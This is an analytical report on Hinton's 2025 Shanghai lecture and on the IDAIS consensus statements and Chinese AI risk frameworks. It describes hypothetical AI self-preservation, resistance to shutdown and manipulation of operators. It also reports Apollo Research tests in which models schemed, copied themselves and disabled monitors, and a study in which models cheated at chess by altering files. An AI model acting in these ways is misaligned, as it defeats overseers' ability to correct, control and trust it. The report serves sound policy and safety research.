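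The fullest text of the lecture comes from Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. It reads as if it was translated into Chinese and back, and it is garbled in places (Hinton discusses "numbers" where he must have meant words), so the phrasing is probably not his. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), a report for the Shanghai business news service Yicai, quotes passages that follow the same argument.

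### Why digital models can pool what they learn

Hinton began with two ideas of intelligence. In one, thinking means applying rules to symbols. In the other, which he credited to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, intelligence starts with learning in a network like the brain. He then described a tiny language model he built in 1985 to reconcile two theories of what words mean, one in which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and another in which its meaning is a bundle of features. The model learned features for each word and how the features of earlier words predict the next one, without storing any sentences.

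He regards today's large language models as descendants of that model, with more input words and more layers of artificial neurons. He compared words to Lego bricks that change shape to fit their neighbours, and concluded that people and language models understand language in nearly the same way. Language models do use learned features, but many linguists would dispute that people do. The rest of the lecture does not depend on this claim, since a chess program can beat any grandmaster without understanding chess as a grandmaster does.

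The lecture depends on a difference between computers and brains. The same digital model runs identically on any number of machines. If someone destroys the hardware, a saved copy can run elsewhere, which is why Hinton (2023) called such a model immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, his abstract for the MIT talk. Running a model this way takes a lot of energy, because transistors need a lot of power to act as reliable switches. A brain runs on about 30 watts and uses the quirks of its own cells, but its knowledge is tied to those cells, so Hinton's connection strengths would be useless in anyone else's brain.

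Copies of a digital model can therefore divide the work of learning. A thousand copies might each read different documents and work out how their own connections should change. The copies then average those changes and all apply the average, so each one learns from all the documents after reading a thousandth of them. Hinton thought this would matter even more for agents acting in the physical world, where one agent can't speed up events but many copies can gather experience at the same time.

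People have to use language instead. Hinton said that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, so even a listener who understands everything receives only about 100 bits a second. The figure for a sentence is plausible, since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, and a 20-word sentence has about 100 letters. The rate is high, since most people need several seconds to say 20 words. Hinton also said that distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one, is inefficient for the same reason, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

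Hinton's figure of 100 bits per sentence covers only human communication. If a copy of a model with a trillion connections passes on one bit about each connection, it sends a trillion bits in one exchange, equivalent to ten billion sentences. A person who heard one sentence every second, day and night, would need more than 300 years to hear that many.

This ratio overstates the machines' advantage. Much of what the copies send each other is noise or repetition, and engineers can compress it heavily without much harm. A person can also learn from a single sentence something that a model needs thousands of examples to learn. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, the gap would still be ten million to one. Companies already pool learning this way when they train large models, by averaging updates across thousands of chips. The method works only between copies of the same model,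 so competing companies can't use it to combine what their models learn.

### Survival, control and the tiger

An AI that knows more than people, as pooling might allow, is not necessarily dangerous. Hinton's argument for danger starts from agents, which pursue goals by setting themselves subgoals. He expected a capable agent to adopt the subgoals of staying in operation and gaining more control, whatever its task. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because many different final goals lead to the same useful means. Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

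Hinton then addressed the objection that people could turn such a system off. He thought the system would persuade its operators not to. He said people would be like three-year-olds compared with AI, and that adults find it very easy to manipulate a three-year-old.

Hinton compared humanity to someone who keeps a charming tiger cub as a pet. The owner must either train the cub so that he can be sure it won't kill him when it grows up, or get rid of it. Hinton ruled out getting rid of AI because it is too useful in medicine, education, climate research and the design of new materials, and because other countries would keep it even if one gave it up. That leaves training it never to want to harm people, which nobody yet knows how to do.

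Hinton has described the danger differently at different times. At the Toronto lecture, his best guess was that AI would take over, and he hoped he was wrong, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, Jin and Qian report. The two statements are compatible, since people could lose control to AI and still survive. But neither is based on a calculation, and they mainly show that he takes the danger seriously.

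### How well the takeover argument holds up

Hinton told the forum that nearly all experts expect AI to become more intelligent than people. They disagree widely about when, and his argument for cooperating now is weaker if it takes a century. The claim that capable agents will seek survival and control is a prediction based on reasoning about goals. The reasoning is sound for an agent whose only goal is its task, but whether real systems will be like that depends on how developers train them.

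Rogelberg (2025), writing in Fortune's Chinese edition, cited two studies that predated Hinton's speech in support of his view. The first, almost certainly by Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, was updated in January 2025. It found that models could "scheme", meaning pursue goals that conflict with those of the people using them. Apollo gave models a goal and then let them discover, for example, that their developers planned to replace them. In some runs a model tried to copy itself to another machine or disable the software monitoring it. In the second study, published in March, models playing chess cheated by altering the game's files or consulting a chess engine.

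The first study bears directly on survival. But Apollo set up the conflict on purpose and, in many of the tests, told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results show what a model can do under pressure, not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The chess study is about winning by forbidden means rather than survival, but it makes it harder to assume that an agent will follow the rules its users had in mind. The Shanghai Consensus, which Hinton signed the day before his lecture, went further and said that some systems already have the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

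Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has been the most prominent critic of this argument. He has long held that the wish to dominate comes from humans' evolution as a social species, not from intelligence. Hinton can answer that the agents he describes need only a goal and the ability to plan. LeCun's stronger argument is that developers decide a system's objectives, so they can design one that acts only within fixed guardrails, and accepting a shutdown could be one of them.

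Hinton and LeCun disagree less about how to make AI safe than their public quarrels suggest. In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for people as a mother cares for her baby. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. Both think that safety has to come from the goals built into a system. LeCun is much more confident that engineers will get those goals right, and he expects them to have time to correct their mistakes. Hinton fears that a mistake in a system cleverer than its designers might be impossible to correct.

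Other critics object to what Hinton leaves out. University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton's lecture on AI* (2025) records that after the Bristol lecture, Melissa Gregg, a professor there, asked who is building AI, and on whose behalf, given the narrow leadership of the companies involved. That question is fair and would matter even if Hinton were right. Cybernetic Forests' critical essay *Thoughts on Hinton* traces many fears of AI doom to a wider unease about a world in which words persuade whether or not they are true. That unease may help explain why people find Hinton convincing, but it doesn't tell us whether he is wrong.

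### Why rival states might cooperate

Hinton accepted that governments would struggle to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal weapons and misinformation, because they use them against each other or see them differently. But "people cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Yicai, and he thought preventing an AI takeover was an exception because no government wants AI to replace people. He thought a government that found a way to prevent it would gladly tell the others.

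He therefore proposed an international community of AI safety agencies from the leading AI countries, which would study how to train highly intelligent AI to be benevolent. Each country would do its research under its own control, presumably on its own best models, and share the methods that worked without having to reveal how it made those models intelligent. A network of national AI safety institutes had existed since November 2024, but China was not a member.

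Hinton's proposal assumes that governments believe in the danger, and that methods for making AI benevolent can be separated from methods for making it clever. The second assumption is doubtful for current techniques, since much safety training also makes a model more useful. A country that shared its best methods might therefore help a competitor improve its products.

Shared fear also may not make anyone slow down. A company or country that moves fast keeps most of the gains but shares the risk with everyone else. Hinton's network would make it easier to be careful, because members could share techniques instead of each having to discover them, but a developer in a hurry could still skip them.

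Hinton may also have grouped the other dangers too broadly. Two governments that hack each other won't cooperate to end hacking, but neither wants a terrorist group to build a pathogen, and governments have long thought about such weapons.

### The dialogue with Zhou Bowen

Later that afternoon Hinton joined Zhou Bowen on stage at the Scientific Frontiers plenary. Zhou first asked whether today's models could have subjective experiences. Hinton answered with a puzzle. If you throw many thin rods into the air and freeze time, are more of them within one degree of vertical or within one degree of horizontal? Most people say the numbers are about equal, but about 114 times as many are near horizontal. A rod can be vertical in only one way, but it can be horizontal while pointing in any compass direction. Hinton's ratio is correct, since about 1.7 percent of randomly oriented rods lie within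 a degree of horizontal and about 0.015 percent within a degree of vertical. For flat discs the answer is reversed.

Hinton argued that people can use a word correctly all their lives and still have a wrong theory of what it means. He thinks this has happened with "subjective experience". He went on to say that "current multimodal chatbots are already conscious", in the words of Zhang (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai*. (Multimodal systems handle images or sound as well as text.) Zhou said the view might shock many of the researchers present.

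The puzzle supports the claim that people are wrong about what consciousness is, but not the claim that chatbots are conscious. In Big Technology's interview *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton also points to researchers writing that a chatbot was "aware" of being tested, and argues that "aware" means conscious in everyday speech. Critics reply that a model can behave this way without experiencing anything, and the interviewer describes Hinton as very much an outlier. His warning about takeover does not depend on chatbots being conscious, since an agent could resist being switched off whether or not it felt anything.

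On safety, Zhou asked about Hinton's idea of separating different AI abilities. Hinton corrected him, saying he meant a single AI that developers train to be intelligent by one set of methods and to be kind by another. Zhou liked the idea but doubted that one method for kindness would work at every level of intelligence. He compared it to Newton's laws, which work at low speeds but fail near the speed of light, where physicists need Einstein's. Hinton agreed that the methods would probably have to change as systems became more intelligent, and said this was a reason to begin the research now.

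Zhou's objection fits his 45-degree law, under which safety has to keep pace with capability. If he is right that kindness methods work only for systems of about the same intelligence, Hinton's network would be harder to run. The country with the most advanced model would have to develop methods for that model and share them, which might reveal something about how the model works. Countries further behind would have little to offer in return.

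### What Hinton told officials in private

Hinton met senior officials at least twice. On 24 July he saw Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Andrew Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. According to Concordia AI, he also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the conference.

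The readout of the first meeting that Geopolitechs translated credits the four guests jointly with admiring Shanghai's progress and saying that AI brings both opportunities and challenges, that development and safety matter equally, and that the world needs to cooperate. The shorter English version from the Shanghai Municipal Government includes the praise and the call for cooperation but omits the guests' statement about safety. Neither version separates Hinton's remarks from Schmidt's.

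According to the readout of the second meeting, Long said China "attaches great importance to both the development and safety of AI". Hinton said AI carries multiple safety risks, must stay under human control, and is a promising area for all countries to cooperate on. None of the readouts mentions a specific risk.

Concordia AI inferred that Hinton probably raised loss of control, because his public speeches that week were largely about it. The inference is reasonable, and he later gave it some support. Chang and Hsiao, in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, summarise a Financial Times report in which he said that many Chinese officials understood the existential risk better than their Western counterparts, and mentioned being invited to discussions in Shanghai about AI's dangers. Hinton was an invited guest judging his hosts by a few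 conversations, so his remarks are good evidence that the subject came up, weaker evidence of what officials believe, and no evidence of what they intend to do.

### Bengio and Russell

Yoshua Bengio also gave a Main Forum keynote, which Concordia AI lists among the speeches that featured safety prominently. What he said is much less well documented than Hinton's lecture, but he was making a related case elsewhere that year. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describing an event in Montreal at which he spoke, cited mounting evidence that the most capable systems act deceptively and to preserve themselves, and called for safety to be built in by design.

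Russell took part in a Main Forum panel with Yao, Mundie, Zhou and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In an interview, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025), he hoped the industry could reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to be first to create superintelligent machines. Developers could then concentrate on making sure that people stay in control of AI and can trust it. He said only technology of that kind has value.

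That last remark is his real argument against racing. An arms race makes sense if the winner gets something worth having, but a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't control. The reasoning is good, but it won't persuade someone who thinks control will be easy, or who fears a rival's AI more than a loss of control. Russell also warned at the conference that a bubble could burst if the enormous investment in AI did not pay off quickly, and that AI able to do most intellectual work could leave many educated people unemployed.

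### Schmidt and Shum on red lines

Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, interviewed Schmidt on stage. Schmidt, who runs a rocket company and is not a safety researcher, proposed more specific subjects for governments than the scientists had. He wanted the United States and China to discuss whether AI may control weapons, copy itself, or learn on its own without permission. He said the red lines were still unclear, and that when a system approached one, the response should be talks about how to keep control, not simply a shutdown.

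According to Concordia AI's summary, he also proposed personnel exchanges and raised non-proliferation, meaning efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Shum called for cooperation on basic research and for regular talks on specific topics to build trust. The conference's press release, WAIC (2025), covers weapons, self-replication and the spread of AI technology but does not mention personnel exchanges or use the term "non-proliferation".

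Schmidt's support for non-proliferation is hard to reconcile with his support for open models. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Schmidt said openness speeds up innovation but lets users remove safety restrictions, whereas a company can control a closed model more easily. He still advised against giving up openness and wanted countries to improve the protections together. He did not explain how protections could survive once users have the model. His long-term solution was to train AI so that it "never learns to do bad things", as Tang (2025) worded it in *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*. He conceded in the same conversation that no method yet makes AI follow rules completely, and cited an American study in which models lied and cheated after slight prompting.

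Schmidt was also more relaxed about competition than Russell. He recalled that Google's rivalry with Microsoft and Apple had pushed the whole industry forward, and suggested that rivalry between countries could do the same. The comparison is weak for the risks he had just listed, because a phone company that releases a bad product loses money itself, while the harm from an AI system that copies itself out of anyone's control won't stop at the company or country that built it.

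He argued that the two governments could reach agreement, quoting Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, as saying that the two sides can agree as long as they have common goals. They had, after all, established diplomatic relations from nothing. He and Mundie had written a book on AI with Kissinger, who told Shum at the 2021 conference that he was deeply worried about AI, according to Fan (2025), in *Cooperation on AI hailed at WAIC*.

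### How Chinese media reported the visitors

Chinese business and technology outlets reported Hinton's warnings plainly, and Yicai put the takeover risk in its headline. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that the audience at a later session stood to applaud him and that his tiger comparison spread widely on Chinese social media. Chinese already had an equivalent idiom, 养虎为患, "to rear a tiger and invite disaster". In December, after the conference, the founder of the business outlet TMTPost interviewed him about maternal instincts (Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

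Reports of Schmidt's talk concentrated on cooperation, its main subject. The headline of *施密特与沈向洋议AI* (Li, 2025), a report for the news site Huanqiu, summarized the talk as competing for development and cooperating to hold the bottom line. Fan's article in China Daily, though, included Schmidt's warning that users can remove the safety restrictions from open models.

Official accounts of Hinton were more selective. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), a report on the Scientific Frontiers plenary, calls his dialogue with Zhou "thought-provoking" but does not mention conscious chatbots or the problem of training AI to be kind. Shanghai Municipal Government's *What can we learn from AI empowerment* (2025) presents the views of Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Mundie as support for an international network for "cooperation and exchanges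 in AI", whereas Hinton had asked for a network of safety agencies to prevent an AI takeover.

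## What did scientists from both sides sign or plan beside the conference?

Just before attending WAIC in 2025, Hinton took part in the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. In this series, senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint recommendations about extreme risks from AI. The participants signed the Shanghai Consensus, the main written agreement to come out of that week. Other experts held a workshop beside the conference on how to respond to an AI emergency.

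### How the dialogues work

Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023. The research non-profit FAR.AI organised it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, whose house near Oxford was the venue, according to FAR.AI Staff's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum has hosted the dialogues since. It was still a FAR.AI project when it ran the second with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). It says it takes no money from AI companies. Its partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads.

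In Beijing and Venice, the scientists spent the first day discussing the risks and possible remedies, and wrote up their conclusions as a statement. They then presented it to senior officials and chief executives in Beijing, and to a group of policymakers in Venice. Attendees do not have to sign. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded, reported that more than 20 experts attended the first dialogue and that only some of them signed. The organisers publish the final text and the names, but no drafts or objections, so readers can see what the signatories could all accept but not what they dropped to reach agreement.

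The statements are published in English and Chinese, and the two versions don't always match. In the English text from Ditchley, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese text they believe that it will.

### What the first three statements asked for

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the Ditchley statement with its 19 signatories. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models, and to require outside audits of developers. They also proposed red lines, but did not say where the lines should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies.

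The Beijing statement of March 2024 answered that. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
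- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

A regulator would still need a number or a test to apply words such as "unduly" and "substantially." The signatories proposed an international audit of each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing it.

In Venice in September 2024, scientists signed another statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, so developers of the most capable systems should submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Models that crossed an early-warning threshold, set below each red line, would face stricter checks. The signatories also wanted national authorities to draw up a shared plan for severe AI incidents.

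Of the early statements, the Venice statement gives the most detail on how one country might check another's claims. It suggests independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Most of these methods still needed research, which the signatories asked governments and philanthropists to fund.

### The Shanghai Consensus

The Chinese title of the 2025 statement translates as "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". The signatories warned of growing evidence that advanced future systems may deceive people and escape their control. They also said that some systems already have the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

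Concordia AI considers this the main change, because earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. That is true for loss of control, but on misuse, the Ditchley signatories had already written that users could easily get around the safety filters of the time.

According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the statement backs its claim with several examples and case studies. A test shows that a model is capable of deceiving its operators if the model does so even once, under any conditions, but evidence of propensity must show that it tends to do so when nobody has pushed it. Experiments like Apollo Research's, described in the previous section, are therefore good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because Apollo put pressure on the models.

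The signatories called on governments to require safety assurances from developers, meaning rigorous evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring before and after release. They also called on countries to agree on global, verifiable red lines for what AI systems must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Finally, they called for investment in AI that is safe by design.

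The evidence of deception makes the first request harder to meet. A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Monitoring after release helps, because the model has real opportunities to misbehave, but by then people are already using it. This is a strong argument for the third request. If researchers could build systems that are safe by design, regulators would depend less on detecting deception in finished models.

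The red lines also changed. Three of the five Beijing lines, on self-replication or self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception, forbid a system from even having the ability. The Shanghai lines concern behaviour, so a developer could presumably keep a model that can copy itself as long as it never does. Companies may find the Shanghai lines easier to accept, but compliance is harder to check, because an inspector can test for an ability quickly and would have to monitor behaviour for as long as the model runs.

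| | Ditchley, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Serious risk from future systems | Risk could grow greatly as AI nears human intelligence | Catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" | Some current systems can and do undermine safety efforts |
| Red lines | Proposed, not listed | Five listed | Beijing's lines, plus early-warning thresholds | Global, verifiable and about behaviour |
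| Who checks | Regulators and independent auditors | Developers must prove safety; an international audit checks national rules | National authorities and independent auditors; in time, an international body | Developers test and monitor; an international body coordinates verification |
| Spending on safety | At least a third of AI research budgets | At least a third | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending | No figure in IDAIS's summary |

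Over the four statements, the scientists became more worried and somewhat more precise about what to forbid. They left open who would verify compliance, and have never named an existing organisation for the job, estimated its cost or said what happens if a country refuses inspectors. The Shanghai body would "coordinate" verification, which suggests that national authorities would each inspect their own country. Rival governments would then have to trust each other's inspectors.

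### Who signed, and who did not

Jin and Qian independently confirmed that Hinton signed with more than 20 other experts. IDAIS lists 32 names, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. About half are from Chinese institutions, and eight of the 32 worked for one of the three host organisations.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua have the most obvious access to China's leadership. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying are less famous but may matter more in practice. Both hold posts in the industry alliance that published the Chinese companies' safety commitments. Nobody from CAICT had signed any of the earlier statements. If Chinese testers ever act on the requests, these two are well placed to arrange it, though their signatures do not bind CAICT.

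Zhou Bowen is not on the list of signatories, although IDAIS names him among the prominent participants, his laboratory co-hosted the dialogue, and two of the laboratory's research scientists signed. The organisers gave no reason, and he may have preferred to leave the signing to his staff.

Few companies are represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed, as he had in Venice, and so did a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and the head of RealAI, a Chinese AI security company. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in the United States, also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. No signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft, or with Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei or Tencent. Support from Chinese developers had been broader in Beijing, where the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed. Neither company appears on the Shanghai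 list, and it isn't clear from the list whether their people declined or weren't asked.

No government signed, although the requests are addressed mainly to governments. Two Singaporean officials had signed the Venice statement. After the Shanghai discussions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom IDAIS does not name. Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining on 24 July, while the dialogue was still going on, so that may have been one of these presentations. The Shanghai Municipal Government reported Hinton's meeting with Chen. IDAIS reported that officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing statement but did not describe their reaction to the Shanghai one.

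*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations, though that could mean only that a diplomat read them.

### The workshop on AI crises

Concordia AI also hosted a workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI" on the sidelines of WAIC in 2025. Its co-hosts were the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab and two Tsinghua bodies, I-AIIG and the Center for International Security and Strategy. Participants came from China, elsewhere in Asia, Europe, and North and South America, and worked in industry, academia, think tanks and international organisations. Concordia AI did not list government officials among them.

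The title points to a real gap. If an AI system disabled a hospital network in one country and investigators traced it to servers in another, the two governments would need to know quickly whom to call, what to tell each other, and whether the attack was deliberate. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting and contingency plans for this sort of emergency. Several of them, including Xue Lan, Robert Trager of Oxford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Carnegie, had ties to the workshop's hosts.

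The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was in the room. The hosts could still have published the main points without names, but Concordia AI's newsletter gave only the title, the hosts and the kinds of people who came. The workshop is evidence that Chinese and Western participants were willing to discuss the subject together, but the newsletter does not show whether they agreed about anything.

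### London and Singapore, 2026

IDAIS met for a fifth time from 17 to 19 April 2026 at the Royal Society in London. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants drafted and signed their statement over the three days, with all four founders of the series present. The subject this time was misuse. The signatories predicted that, on current trends, people with minimal resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said that biological misuse was "not far behind".

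The London requests are more practical than the Shanghai ones. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which prints the statement in both languages, proposes that governments and developers agree on thresholds for cyber capability. Developers would test any model above the threshold before release and delay the release if necessary. The signatories wanted to write this into a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open models, which cannot be recalled once released. They also asked governments to require screening of DNA orders.

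They were less ambitious about verification. Each leading AI country would build its own capacity to test models, and the text proposes no global red lines or international body to verify them. It mentions loss of control only as a later danger, for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

At WAIC, Hinton had also objected that governments won't cooperate on cyberattacks because they use them against each other. The London statement avoids this objection by limiting the problem to non-state actors, which its English and Chinese versions define differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private contractor who hacks for a state could therefore count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. The English version puts the stakes at trillions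 of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese version at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

Many of the same people met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), came out in July. Seven of the 14 members of its steering committee had signed the Shanghai Consensus: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Zhou Bowen was also on the committee. Another seven Shanghai signatories, including Hu Naying, contributed to the report, so it is not an independent check on the Shanghai group's views.

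It partly supports them. Bengio and colleagues write that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now a major practical challenge for safety testing, and they want evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

The Singapore Consensus drew on people from more companies. Its more than 100 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appears on the Shanghai list. They contributed as individuals. Unlike the Shanghai document, the Singapore Consensus ranks research problems and describes itself as "not a policy document", so contributors did not have to accept red lines, outside audits or delayed releases.

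## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework work?

The Shanghai Consensus, which scientists signed in July 2025, called for verifiable red lines but did not explain how a tester would know that a model was getting close to one. The Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented at WAIC the same week, provides a procedure for this. It grew out of the 45-degree law, a principle that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, introduced at the conference a year earlier.

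### The 45-degree law

Zhou presented the law in July 2024, in his closing remarks at Concordia AI's side forum. He expected the risks to grow as the technology approached what he called "SuperAI", and he named malicious use, loss of control and risks to society as a whole. He said that capability and safety should advance together and that developers should balance their investment in the two. He also suggested setting yellow lines and red lines.

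Five months later, Yang, Lu and colleagues put the idea in writing in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), with Zhou as corresponding author. Their graph plots safety against capability, so the two increase equally along a 45-degree line. They think the industry is far below that line and call the result "crippled AI". They say developers mostly wait for a finished model to show faults and then patch them. Red-teaming finds some weaknesses but can't cover every threat, people can tamper with the watermarks on AI-generated content, and guardrails added after training tend to make a model less useful.

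The red lines lie towards the bottom right of the graph, where a very capable system has few safeguards. Yang and colleagues took them from the statement IDAIS scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, which is direct evidence that the dialogues influenced a Chinese laboratory's own safety work. The yellow line is an earlier threshold, beyond which a model needs stricter safety checks instead of only basic testing. Yang and colleagues intended it to complement company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

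### What is one unit of safety?

Yang and colleagues want capability and safety to improve "at the same rate", but they define no unit for either. The angle of a line on a graph of the two means something only if their units are comparable. If a laboratory doubled every number on its safety scale, a 45-degree line would steepen to about 63 degrees, even though its models had not changed.

Capability is hard to measure on a single scale. In the laboratory's test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini outscored the older GPT-4o by about 4 points on one coding test and by almost 67 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. A developer trying to follow the law couldn't tell from these scores how much safer the newer model had to be. Safety is even harder to measure because it depends on who is attacking. A model may refuse every dangerous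 request from ordinary users but comply with a skilled attacker's, and it becomes less safe when someone discovers a new method of attack, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

A model that begins far below the line and improves in safety and capability at the same rate also stays just as far below it. Yang and colleagues clearly want developers to close the gap, and they allow some flexibility "within a defined range", but they don't say how wide that range is. They also don't choose between speeding up safety research and slowing down capability development as ways to catch up. Those are very different policies, and a principle that fits both is easy for officials to endorse, as Huo Fupeng did at the 2025 safety plenary.

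The Framework avoids the problem of units because it doesn't use the slope. Testers instead ask whether a particular model could help cause a particular kind of harm, and evidence can at least partly answer that question.

### The causal ladder and the L1 to L5 scale

Yang and colleagues also proposed a technical route back to the line, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The ladder rises from noticing patterns, to predicting what an action will do, to imagining what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

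The bottom layer of the laboratory's version is approximate alignment, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers or make it forget harmful data. In the intervenable layer above it, people can follow a model's reasoning and correct it, for example by giving feedback or changing its internal workings. In the top, reflectable layer, a model would predict the consequences of its own decisions and correct itself. Yang and colleagues related five levels of trustworthiness to these layers: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Systems at higher levels would rely more on reflection. They placed language models such as Llama and Qwen at the perception level, and OpenAI's o1-preview at the reasoning level because it did some checking against safety policies as it reasoned.

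In his keynote at the Scientific Frontiers plenary in July 2025, Zhou proposed another scale, from L1 to L5, which pairs levels of general AI with safety standards. A system at L4, which he called "Architect", outperforms 99 percent of human experts in many fields. According to Concordia AI, he said that such a system should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to ensure its safety. He presumably meant that it should keep examining and revising its own conduct as it develops, as in the reflectable layer.

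Testers could in principle check the capability half of L4 by giving a system and a sample of experts the same tasks. The safety half is much vaguer, and it relies partly on the system to keep itself safe. A system that reflects on its behaviour might reach a bad conclusion, or learn to appear thoughtful during tests. The scale does account for a doubt Zhou raised with Hinton the same afternoon, that methods that keep one generation of AI safe may fail for the next.

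### The risks that the Framework covers

The Framework is a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, with six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Most of this comes from ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the usual steps of risk management as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and describes the use of these methods for frontier AI as still comparatively limited.

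In the identification stage, the laboratory sorts risks by their source, according to its project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine the people in charge. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions that must deal with it.

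The definition of loss of control includes a passive form, in which human oversight gradually shrinks. That form doesn't fit its stated source very well, because people could keep handing over decisions to systems that never resisted anyone.

The laboratory's tests cover seven areas:

| Area | Kind of risk | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Misuse | Ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and produce working attacks |
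| Biological and chemical | Misuse | Hazardous knowledge, help with failed laboratory work, and readiness to refuse |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Misuse | Ability to shift the opinions of people or other models, especially by hidden or unfair means |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Loss of control | Statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, and deliberate underperformance in tests |
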